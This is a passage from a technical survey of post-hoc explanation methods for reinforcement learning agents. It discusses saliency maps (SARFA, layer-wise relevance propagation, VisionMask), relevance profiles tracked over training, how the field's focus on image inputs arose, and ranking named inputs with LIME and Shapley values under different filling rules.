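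The queen's score drops to 0, as intended. The pawn's score would be 0.59 if K were 1, and it falls only to 0.48. Iyer and colleagues' measure would give the pawn 0, because the Q-value of the chosen move is the same without it. The divergence can be larger in real chess positions, which offer dozens of moves, so SARFA may reduce the scores of pieces like the pawn more strongly there, but the formula still doesn't exclude them.

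SARFA needs only Q-values, so it also works on agents without gradients. Puri and colleagues used it on the chess engine Stockfish, which searches ahead and evaluates positions by heuristic rules. They gave 40 club-strength players 15 chess puzzles, some with a saliency map for the engine's move and some without.

| | No map | SARFA | Blur-style score | Object-masking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
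| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Puri and colleagues write that object-masking maps were slightly better than no map, but their figures show that players did far worse with them. The experiment supports the claim that SARFA picks out pieces that matter for the tactic, but it isn't evidence of how the engine works, since a map that highlights the right pieces would help players however the engine found the move.

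In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, so an important piece scored higher than an unimportant one about 92% of the time. The area stayed the same after Puri and colleagues removed a piece that the experts considered unimportant.

They also point out limits that apply to most methods of this kind. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters. It can also create impossible positions, so they never remove the king. Finally, removing one piece at a time misses cases in which one input can substitute for another. If an agent relied on whichever was higher, the ball or the opponent's paddle, replacing either one alone in the scene above would leave its score at 0.3, and both would appear irrelevant. Shapley values, which are calculated by testing inputs in many combinations, are one remedy.

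### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats a network's output as an amount of relevance and traces it back to the pixels. It divides the relevance among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer, keeping the total the same. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used LRP on image classifiers and Atari agents in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

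The rule for dividing relevance is a matter of choice. A common one, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately:

share of input i = (α · z_i⁺ / Σ z⁺ − β · z_i⁻ / Σ z⁻) · relevance of the neuron

Here z_i is the input multiplied by its weight, and the plus and minus signs mark positive and negative contributions. Agent A's score of 0.3 consists of +0.8 from the ball and −0.5 from its own paddle. With α = 1 and β = 0, the ball receives all 0.3 and the paddle nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, the ball receives 0.6 and the paddle −0.3. The paddle gets zero under the first setting because that setting ignores negative contributions, not because of a baseline. For the layer nearest the pixels, Lapuschkin and colleagues used other rules, which share relevance equally or in proportion to the squared weights.

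Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes little computation because it needs no altered screens, but it requires full access to the network. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) develops a variant, LRP-argmax, whose maps highlight smaller areas. This is meant to help people read maps for many screens quickly and see how they fit together in the agent's strategy.

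### What the blur maps showed about Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders for 40 million frames each and recorded their games with saliency maps overlaid. The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. The maps suggested that the agent's output depended on little except the position of its own paddle while the ball approached, and almost entirely on the ball after the shot. From watching the games without maps, the researchers had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. With the maps, they concluded that it had learned a precise routine that works because the game is predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

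The conclusion is plausible, but the map alone doesn't establish it. The agent's memory may have supplied the ball's position. Greydanus and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they explain that the ball moves so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check each frame. Weitkamp and colleagues noticed a similar routine in their own Pong agent largely by watching it, although Greydanus and colleagues say that watching the agent play can't give this insight. After the first rally, Weitkamp and colleagues' agent repeated the same shot off the wall in every rally, and it won all 100 test games 21–0. Moving the ball or the opponent mid-rally would test such claims more directly. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), who ran tests of this sort, recommend in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* using saliency maps to explore rather than to explain.

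In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected a promising tunnel site to stand out from early in the game, but the far left of the wall lit up suddenly in the critic's map and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. Because the change was in the critic, it is evidence that the network had begun to predict points from the tunnel, but weaker evidence about how the actor chose its shots.

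The study also compared versions of each agent saved every ten million frames. The Breakout agent's maps were unfocused early in training, but later the actor's map focused on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the corner where the tunnel would go. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps centred on the shield in front of the ship. In fully trained agents, the actor's map highlighted a particular alien before the agent fired.

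The maps were useful for finding faults in some agents that never played well. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors, whose appearance changes as Pac-Man eats the dots, but not to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues therefore checked the reward and found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them.

The most informative experiment used agents whose reliance on a cue was known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move a strong expert agent would make, and trained one set of agents to imitate the expert from these frames. A control set saw random values in the same place and had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart from their play. The maps differed clearly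 in all three games. The test was fairly easy, because the hint sat in a fixed place away from the action, where a blur could affect it without disturbing anything else.

They then asked 31 students to compare a hint agent with a control agent playing Breakout. The students first watched videos of the agents without saliency maps and answered questions, then watched the same videos with the maps.

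| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who correctly picked the control agent rose from 11 to 18 of 31 after they saw the maps, so 13 still didn't pick it. When asked what information the hint agent mainly used, 67.7% said the ball without maps, and 67.7% chose the hint pixels with them. No group watched the films twice without maps, so part of the change might come from the second viewing. But the maps are the likelier cause, because many students explained that they had changed their minds because the agent was following "the green dots".

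### Training a network to draw the maps

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisionMask, a second neural network that learns to draw saliency maps for a trained agent. They object to blurring one area of the image at a time because it ignores the joint effect of several areas. When the agent is shown only the regions that a map made by blurring highlights, it often chooses a different action.

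VisionMask draws one mask for every possible action, with values from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Pixels with a value of 1 remain visible, and the background colour replaces pixels with a value of 0. The agent's weights stay frozen while VisionMask trains on its recorded decisions, and three goals shape the masks:

- With the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action, and the masks for other actions should make it less likely.
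- With the inverse of a mask, which shows only what the mask hides, the agent should have no preference among its actions.
- A mask should cover only a small part of the screen, such as a tenth.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros, three Atari games and a driving simulation. One measure was how often the agent made the same choice when it saw only the part of the screen selected by the map. VisionMask scored highest in all six environments, with 95.9% in Super Mario Bros, 99.6% in Seaquest and 98.1% in the driving simulation. The blur maps scored 16.9%, 44.6% and 92.7% in the same three, and SARFA's scores were similar to those of the blur maps.

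These figures overstate the gap because VisionMask is trained to keep the agent's choice the same, while the blur method and SARFA were not designed to produce masks. A fairer comparison is with Explainer, an earlier method that also learns its masks, which scored 92.2%, 95.3% and 95.0%. A learned mask shows a region that is enough to make the agent choose the action, but this may not be the region that led to the choice on the full screen.

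The choice of baseline also mattered in Super Mario Bros, where Zuo and colleagues tried four ways of filling in the hidden pixels. They revealed the screen piece by piece, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's probability for its action recovered. The score was highest with the background (67.5), followed by a blur (56.9), the average colour (54.5) and black (51.7). When they deleted the top-ranked pixels instead, black gave the best result. A ranking of methods may depend on how the researchers hide pixels.

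Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and more than 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. Participants did not have to predict the agent's next action, so the study measures satisfaction more than understanding. Iyer and colleagues' maps brought no significant improvement on that task.

### Following the maps through training

A single map is easy to over-interpret, and a person can't look through thousands. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned maps into numbers they could track during training. They labelled the objects in a fixed set of 50 screens, computed LRP maps for them, and added up the relevance that fell on each object. The resulting profile shows each object's share of relevance, such as that of the ball, the paddle or the bricks. Because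 the screens stay the same, any change in the profile comes from the agent's weights.

One study compared four training algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each algorithm. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had improved much. Later, the bricks' share of the relevance rose to about 60% for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% for two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, even though A2C and PPO scored about as well as QR-DQN.

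Beylier and colleagues then checked whether the difference affected play. When they changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks did not hurt any of them. This experiment provides much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because it confirmed a weakness that the profile had suggested. It doesn't show that DQN always has this weakness, since the algorithms also differed in settings such as the size of the store of past experience from which DQN learns.

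A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with an extra ball. In one variant the extra ball was worth nothing, and in another the agent earned a reward whenever its paddle hit the extra ball. The profiles of agents from the two variants hardly overlapped. In test scenes where an agent could reach only one of the balls, it mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance in its profile, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents from the first variant still gave some relevance to the worthless ball, and sometimes went for it.

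In a third experiment, the agent controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and pressed one of four buttons according to a colour on a display. It received a picture and information about the arm, such as its joint angles. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied more on the arm information than on the picture. Agents trained with moving buttons relied significantly more on the buttons in the picture. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons overfitted by memorising the button positions. Moving the buttons for those same agents would test this more directly than training a new group.

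The main results held when Beylier and colleagues replaced LRP with gradient and blurring methods, so they are less likely to be artifacts of one kind of map. But someone has to decide beforehand which objects the profiles include, and Beylier and colleagues add that the profiles may miss relations between objects, such as distances. Agent A's score, for example, is the gap between two heights. Its profile would list the ball and the paddle separately without showing that the agent compares them.

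## Were most post-hoc methods made for agents that see images, and why?

Nearly all the saliency maps described above explain agents that play from a screen, and Heuillet and colleagues remarked in 2020 that most of the post-hoc methods they found were for agents with visual input. This could give the impression that explaining agents after training mostly means explaining what they see.

The claim is based on the three references that the survey's diagram of the field lists under post-hoc explainability. One describes the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other two come from a single project on agents that play the arcade game Frogger, and the survey's summary table puts them in one row.

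### What "visual" can refer to

An agent's input can be visual, and so can the form of an explanation. A video game can also seem like a visual task even if the agent never receives the screen. Heuillet and colleagues make their claim about the input, but they don't record what each agent receives. Their summary table has a column for the form of the explanation, and their diagram colours each reference by whether its explanations use images, text or diagrams.

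In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) trained several agents with different abilities to play Frogger, a video game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. Their program then picks out short video clips that show people what an agent does well and badly.

The agent's input probably isn't visual. The method counts how often the agent visited each state and what happened next. It estimates the probability of reaching state s′ by taking action a in state s as

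P(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of times this led to s′. If the agent moved left 20 times in the same state and a car hit the frog on five of those occasions, the estimate is 0.25. The calculation is only useful if the same states keep coming back, and a screen with thousands of pixels rarely repeats exactly. With a new screen at every step, each estimate would rest on a single visit. Heuillet and colleagues also list the agent's algorithm as plain Q-learning, which traditionally uses a table. Both facts suggest that the agent received a short description of the frog's surroundings.

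The method doesn't depend on the agent seeing the screen, even if this agent did. Sequeira and Gervasio state that it works with any type of observation, and they criticise image-based methods because these don't carry over to other tasks. Only one of the three references is therefore a clear example of a method made for visual input.

Four cases from this report show how input, explanation and task can come apart:

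| | Is the agent's input an image? | Is the explanation an image? | Is the task a video game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur maps for Atari agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video clips of Frogger agents | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| SARFA maps for the chess engine Stockfish | No, a chess position | Yes | No |
| Replacement scores for paddle agent A | No, three numbers | No, a table of scores | Yes |

The last two rows also show that Sequeira and Gervasio go too far in their criticism. Changing part of the input and seeing how the output responds works just as well on chess pieces or the height of a paddle as on an image. Blurring, one way of doing this, does need an image because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours.

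### Counting methods by the input they need

Saulières has a much larger sample than Heuillet and colleagues. He started from 12 earlier surveys, followed their references, searched Google Scholar, and included work up to 2024. He doesn't sort papers by the agent's input either, but his tables show what kind of method each paper uses, and most kinds suit a particular sort of input.

The table below sorts his entries by publication year. It includes SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the agent's behaviour around one input. Both score each part of the input.

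| Kind of post-hoc method | Up to 2020 | 2021–2024 | Usual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps from altered screens | 6 | 4 | Images |
| Saliency maps from gradients | 5 | 2 | Images |
| Counterfactual scenes | 0 | 5 | Mostly images |
| SHAP and LIME for single actions | 5 | 11 | Mostly named quantities |
| Surrogate policies | 20 | 15 | Mostly named quantities |
| Total | 36 | 37 | |

Saulières gives totals of 34 surrogates and 15 works on SHAP and LIME, but the rows of his table contain 35 and 16. A few works appear in more than one row, so the table's totals are for entries rather than separate papers.

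Saliency maps account for 17 of the 73 entries. If we count all five works on counterfactual scenes as image methods, the total is 22, or 30%. Saulières also lists 15 works that produce maps with attention mechanisms. Most of these build the mechanism into the network, so they aren't post-hoc, and including all of them would raise the share to only 37 of 88, or 42%. He lists another 21 works that summarise a policy by showing sequences or important states. Many of these could be used with any input, so including them would lower the share.

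The claim is therefore wrong for post-hoc methods as a whole, and was already wrong in 2020. Saulières lists 20 surrogate works from that year or earlier, compared with 11 on saliency maps. Heuillet and colleagues include no surrogate policies among their post-hoc references. They wrote only about the methods they had encountered, so the claim may be accurate for that narrow selection.

Image-based methods did dominate explanations of single actions up to 2020, with 11 works on saliency maps and five that used SHAP or LIME. Between 2021 and 2024 there were 11 works on SHAP and LIME, six on saliency maps and five on counterfactual scenes. These numbers are small, but they suggest that images no longer dominated this part of the field.

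Huber describes a similar division in his 2024 dissertation on agents with visual input. He says saliency maps are the most common way to explain an agent's individual decisions, and surrogate models are the most common way to explain its whole policy. He adds that researchers tested all the surrogate methods he discusses on named features, because it is hard to fit a readable model to images.

These counts may understate the number of image methods. Saulières says he didn't try to list every work on saliency maps, because the approach is so fashionable. But for image methods to be a majority, he would have to have left about 30 of them out of his 73 entries, and no works of any other kind. He also started from earlier surveys, so his sample inherits their gaps.

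We also can't tell from the table how many of the explained agents saw images, because a method's input can differ from the agent's. At least two of the works on decision trees explain agents that see pixels, but they first turn the screen into a list of objects and their positions, then fit the tree to that list. Finally, a count of published papers doesn't show which methods engineers use, because a company that checks its agents with saliency maps may never publish anything about it.

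### Why researchers concentrated on images

The best-documented reason for the focus on images is that many older methods needed inputs with names and meanings, which individual pixels lack. Sequeira and Gervasio describe an assistant for training operators that responded to a trainee's mistake by showing the correct action, a written justification, and a diagram highlighting the most relevant variable. Saulières describes a 2011 program that advised students on courses by telling them which later courses a choice would make possible.

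Greydanus and colleagues explain that they couldn't use methods of this sort on Atari agents because the methods needed an exact model of how the environment responds to actions and a policy that works from meaningful features, neither of which is available for an agent that plays from the screen. A newer method explained agents using records of their behaviour, but it relied on hand-designed features, which Greydanus and colleagues considered impractical for agents that learn from pixels.

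This explains why agents with visual input needed new methods, but not why these agents received more attention than others. All the early examples above concern named quantities, so work on explaining policies did not begin with images.

Another documented reason is that suitable tools already existed for explaining image classifiers. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace much of modern explainable AI to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They argue that the programme's priorities led researchers to concentrate on systems that make one decision at a time, such as classifiers. Greydanus and colleagues report that they turned to the work on explaining classifiers for ideas, and that they generally found saliency maps the easiest explanations to understand.

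Many agents use the same kind of convolutional network as image classifiers, so explanation methods made for classifiers transferred with little work. Huber points out that researchers could apply gradient maps, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation directly to agents. He adds that before his work, only the methods that alter the input had versions designed for difficulties specific to reinforcement learning.

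The popularity of Atari games shaped where researchers tested saliency maps. Saulières notes that most experiments with these maps used Atari games. Greydanus and colleagues studied six Atari games and chose the A3C algorithm partly because it did well on them. The games are also practical tests because most people can learn the rules in a minute and then judge whether a map makes sense.

It is less certain that Atari caused the focus on images. Researchers could have trained agents on the console's memory instead of the screen, which would have required different explanations. Their interest in learning from pixels probably explains both why they used the screen and part of why the games became popular.

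Researchers also liked saliency maps because they expected them to be easy to read. Greydanus and colleagues argue that existing tools, such as plots that group similar states, mean little to people without training in machine learning. They wanted explanations that such people could follow and that came directly from the agent's network. Heuillet and colleagues list readability for non-experts as a major advantage of saliency maps, but caution that it depends on details such as the colour scheme.

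This is good evidence of what researchers hoped for, but the maps have not always worked as hoped. As described above, they helped some students judge Breakout agents but did not significantly help people predict a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves. Even so, the expectation that people would understand the maps could have encouraged their use.

Public code may also have helped. Greydanus and colleagues published theirs, and Saulières names three later works based on their method, though he doesn't say whether these works used the code. The free Atari software surely made it cheaper to start a project, but free simulators exist for other tasks too.

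Agents with visual input also matter for their own sake. Games make convenient tests, but people would also want explanations from machines that rely on cameras. Huber's dissertation opens with a story about his father's new car, which read traffic signs and adjusted its speed to match. It once slowed down far more than necessary, and the two of them spent the rest of the drive trying to work out whether the car had misread a sign, its cruise control had failed, or they had missed a sign that it had read correctly. A map of what the system responded to could have helped them choose between these explanations.

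Baier and colleagues suggest a more general cause, which is that researchers in each area work on the problems that seem most pressing to them and that suit the information their systems provide. They see no reason in principle why a method from one area shouldn't work in another. If they are right, the focus on images comes more from habit and convenience than from any limit of the methods.

### What the focus cost

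Heuillet and colleagues name defence, finance and medicine as fields in which people will need explanations before they accept an agent. None of the 15 rows in their summary table covers these fields, and most cover games, robots and navigation.

Later studies cover a wider range of agents. The SHAP and LIME studies that Saulières describes include agents that control traffic lights, handle emergencies in a power system, run heating and air conditioning, and defend computer networks against long-running attacks. His survey also includes an agent that reconstructs magnetic resonance images, but that method isn't post-hoc, because the agent applies a sequence of standard image filters that people can understand directly.

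Such examples are too scattered to show which method works best for which kind of agent. Of the 238 works that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method. If a study finds that SHAP gives sensible scores for a traffic-light agent, an engineer still doesn't know whether LIME or a surrogate would have been better, or whether SHAP would do as well on a power grid.

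The focus on images isn't the only reason for this. Researchers can test an agent in an Atari game under controlled conditions without disrupting a real service, while testing outside games is often expensive or risky. Guo, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, a survey about agents for mobile phone networks, that an agent trying out actions in a live network can degrade the service. Outdoor test networks are realistic, but their results are hard to reproduce because nobody controls the interference.

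#### Reading heat maps as attention

A second drawback is the habit of describing these maps in terms of attention. Greydanus and colleagues say their maps show what an agent "attends to", for instance in their account of the Pong agent, but the maps measure only how far the agent's outputs change when part of the image is blurred. A person who attends to the ball is looking at it and thinking about it, and the maps don't measure either.

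This can mislead, as the paddle example showed. A ball at the baseline height scores 0 even though agent A's actions depend on the ball.

The word "attention" is also confusing because some networks contain an attention module. Saulières notes that people also call saliency maps "attention maps" or "attention masks". He lists an early version of Huber's relevance method under attention mechanisms, although Huber computes his maps from a trained network. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "attention map" whether the network used those weights to choose its action or a researcher calculated them afterwards.

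#### Explaining one moment at a time

Methods borrowed from classifiers also explain each decision separately. Baier and colleagues give the example of feature attribution, which may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term aim or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Saulières found only 13 works that explain a sequence of interactions, the fewest for any of his three targets of explanation.

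Scores for named quantities have this weakness too, so it comes from the tools rather than the images. Guo and colleagues give an example from mobile networks, where an agent may lower a transmitter's power to reduce interference, which shortens delays for other users several time steps later. A list of the inputs that mattered when the agent acted would miss this later benefit, which is the reason for the action. Neither better explanations of images nor a switch to numerical inputs would solve this problem.

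### What today's agents receive as input

Researchers still study agents that see images. The VisionMask and relevance-profile studies described above, both from 2025, used Atari games. The relevance-profile study also included the simulated arm, whose agent received joint angles as well as a picture. A map of the picture covers only part of what such an agent uses, so the researchers had to measure the influence of both kinds of input.

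In mobile networks, for example, most of an agent's inputs are numbers. An operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, and reserve each for a type of traffic, such as video or the remote control of machines. An agent then decides how much radio capacity to give each slice. Its inputs include the predicted quality of the radio channel, the length of the data queue, and limits on interference.

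Guo and colleagues describe several ways to explain such agents, including SHAP, surrogates and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have altered the decision, for example, that the agent would not have moved capacity between slices if the predicted delay had been below 0.2 milliseconds. An engineer can check such a statement directly because the network already measures delay.

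Guo and colleagues suggest saliency maps for radio maps and for spectrum waterfalls, which are charts of signal strength by frequency and time. Both are two-dimensional grids of numbers, much like a greyscale image, so methods made for Atari agents could work on them. It therefore matters more whether neighbouring inputs form a pattern that people can see than whether they came from a camera or a screen.

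The survey offers more proposals than results. Guo and colleagues recommend testing agents first in simulation, then on realistic equipment, and finally in a live network where the agent's decisions are recorded but have no effect. They report that standardised comparisons with ordinary agents on large real-world platforms are still scarce. Their work shows that researchers now take agents with numerical inputs seriously, but it isn't evidence that the explanations help operators.

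Text has become another important input. Heuillet and colleagues already included one example in 2020, an agent in a simple grid world that received written instructions such as "Pick the red ball". Developers now train large language models with reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting agents write software or operate a computer. Such an agent may receive a written request, a record of its earlier steps, and screenshots of the computer.

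A saliency map of the screenshot would leave out the request and the record. People know what words mean, unlike individual pixels, so a researcher can delete a sentence from the request and see whether the agent acts differently. But the rest of the request may not make sense without that sentence, just as removing a chess piece can produce an impossible position. The output is also harder to explain, because an Atari agent picks a joystick move from a short list, while a language model builds its action from many small pieces of text, each with its own set of probabilities. If the agent deletes a file, knowing why it chose one word of the command may not help much to explain why it decided to delete anything.

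Language models can also generate explanations. Guo and colleagues describe an approach that uses written prompts to turn a network-slicing agent's decisions into readable sentences. The agent takes numbers as input and the explanation is text, so the method involves no images.

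## How are inputs ranked when they are named quantities instead of pixels?

Many agents outside video games receive a short list of named numbers, such as a car's speed, the length of a queue or the price of electricity. The names let people read a ranking of the inputs without a heat map. The lists are often short enough that researchers can hide the inputs in many combinations, which is much harder with 28,224 pixels. But named quantities tend to rise and fall together, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in the paddle example, which makes it hard to say which of them an agent relies on.

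### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed LIME for classifiers, but it needs only queries, so it also works on agents. The program makes many altered copies of the input and records the output for each. It then looks for a weighted sum g of a few inputs that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black box's output for it, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as z gets further from the original. The weights in g are the explanation.

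If LIME varied the three heights separately, its weights for agent A would be +1 for the ball (b), −1 for the agent's own paddle (p) and 0 for the opponent's paddle (o), the same as the gradients. Scenes from recorded games would not be enough to determine these weights. The ball and the opponent's paddle are always level in those scenes, so 0.5·b + 0.5·o − p fits as well as b − p.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

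They also warn that no weighted sum will fit if the output changes in a complicated way even close to the original input, but the program can measure and report how well the sum fits. Someone also has to choose how quickly π shrinks. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's usual choices can produce scores that don't add up to the output.

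### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's alternative uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the rule with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second party to join always creates the majority, and each party is equally likely to be second, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their unequal numbers of seats.

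For an agent, the inputs take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the agent's output when it knows only the inputs in the set C. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in C come before i. The second is the change in output when the agent is given i in addition to the inputs in C.

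The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known. An input that never makes a difference scores 0, and two inputs that always make the same difference score the same. If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another for the rest, its scores are the average of the two policies' scores, weighted by how often it follows each. Shapley proved that no other scoring rule has all these properties.

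Testing combinations also works for the agent that responds to whichever is higher, the ball or the opponent's paddle. Methods that replace one height at a time miss the influence of both, but Shapley values also account for hiding both together, which lowers the score from 0.3 to 0. Revealing either height first raises the score by 0.3, and revealing the other then adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each height 0.15.

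The drawback is the amount of computation. Every input is either known or hidden, so n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Three inputs have 8 combinations, 16 inputs have 65,536, and 36 inputs have about 69 billion. Each combination also requires averaging over many possible values of the hidden inputs.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's software, avoids most of this work by sampling. One version, Kernel SHAP, tests a sample of the combinations and computes the scores with a weighted regression, as LIME does. The weights come from Shapley's formula, so the results approach the exact values as the number of sampled combinations grows. With 16 inputs, a combination in which one input is known gets about 3,400 times the weight of one in which eight are known.

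### What should replace a hidden input?

Most networks can't run with an input missing, so a program has to fill in values for the hidden ones. One way, which we can call independent filling, is to draw the values from random training scenes, whatever the known inputs are. Conditional filling draws them only from scenes that match the known inputs.

The two rules give different answers for the paddle agents. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are at 0.8, the agent's own paddle is at 0.5, and the height of the agent's paddle is unrelated to the other two heights. Before any input is known, both agents have an average score of 0.

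Under independent filling, learning the ball's height raises agent A's average score from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning the opponent's height changes nothing, so the ball gets 0.3. For agent B, the opponent's paddle gets 0.3 in the same way.

Under conditional filling, suppose agent A is given only the opponent's paddle height, 0.8. The ball is also at 0.8 in every matching scene, so the average score is 0.3, the same as if the agent had also been given the ball's height. Whichever height comes first gets the full 0.3, so each averages 0.15 over the two orders. The result is the same for agent B. Conditional filling uses only the agents' outputs in training scenes, so it can't distinguish A from B, or any other two agents whose outputs match in all of those scenes.

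| Filling rule | Agent A: ball | Agent A: opponent | Agent B: ball | Agent B: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Causal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The agent's own paddle scores 0 in every row because it is at its average height. Like other methods that use a baseline, Shapley values can miss an input that matters when it is at its baseline value.

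Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but their software used independent filling as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with independent filling. Their example has the same structure as the paddle example. Two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the program returns the first. When both are 1, conditional filling gives the second input a score of 0.25 although the program never uses it, while independent filling gives it 0.

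They argue that they are explaining a program whose inputs cause its output. We find out what an input does by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. The resulting combination need not be possible in the world, because we are asking about the program.

Others object that this tests a model on inputs it will never receive. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland made this case for risk models and warned that closely related inputs can get implausibly large scores. For example, a third paddle agent has the score b − p + 2·(b − o), which equals agent A's score whenever the ball and the opponent's paddle are level. Independent filling gives the ball 0.9 and the opponent's paddle −0.6, for a total score of 0.3. These numbers describe the formula correctly, but they are large because of the term 2·(b − o), which is 0 in every training scene.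 Training a neural network can easily leave such terms behind, because they never reduce the agent's reward.

Beechey and colleagues also prefer conditional filling. They argue that an agent's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that networks tend to use every input a little, so it matters less that independent filling gives an unused input exactly 0. The second argument is weak, because conditional filling can hide the large difference between an agent that uses the opponent's paddle a little and one that uses almost nothing else.

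Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose, and they tested both on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would fail to repay a loan. The researchers changed each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. In the second, they trained a model to predict a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes, because it also credits genes that the model ignored but that are closely related to the ones it used.

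The loan result is not very surprising, because for a model of this kind independent filling scores each input by the effect of moving it to its average, which is exactly what the test did. Still, someone who wants to know what an agent's network relies on has the same kind of question as the rejected applicant, so independent filling is the better choice, as long as they check how the agent behaves on the unusual inputs. Conditional filling is useful for finding out which inputs carry information about what the agent will do.

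*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional filling requires another model of how the inputs are related, and that independent filling produces off-distribution inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets inputs independently but keeps to realistic combinations. This doesn't help with the paddle agents, because the only realistic combinations have the ball and the opponent's paddle level, so the scores go back to 0.15 each.

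*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how the inputs affect one another in the environment. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball, so moving the ball to 0.8 also moves the opponent's paddle, but moving the paddle does not move the ball. The resulting scores, in the last row of the table, differ between the agents. Half of agent B's score goes to the ball, because the ball affects B through the opponent. The method requires knowing which inputs affect which, and that is harder to know for a power grid than for Pong.

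### Explaining an action, an estimate or a return

Researchers have also used SHAP on agents that plan flights for drones and operate a robot's lever. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, object that this work did not establish what the scores mean for an agent. Some studies explained the policy and others the value function. Their own framework, SVERL, separates three things that Shapley values can explain:

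- the probability of an action
- the agent's estimate of its return
- the return it actually achieves

For the first two, the program averages the agent's outputs over the states that match the known inputs. For the third, the agent has to act in the state under study with some inputs hidden and then continue normally, which usually requires a simulator.

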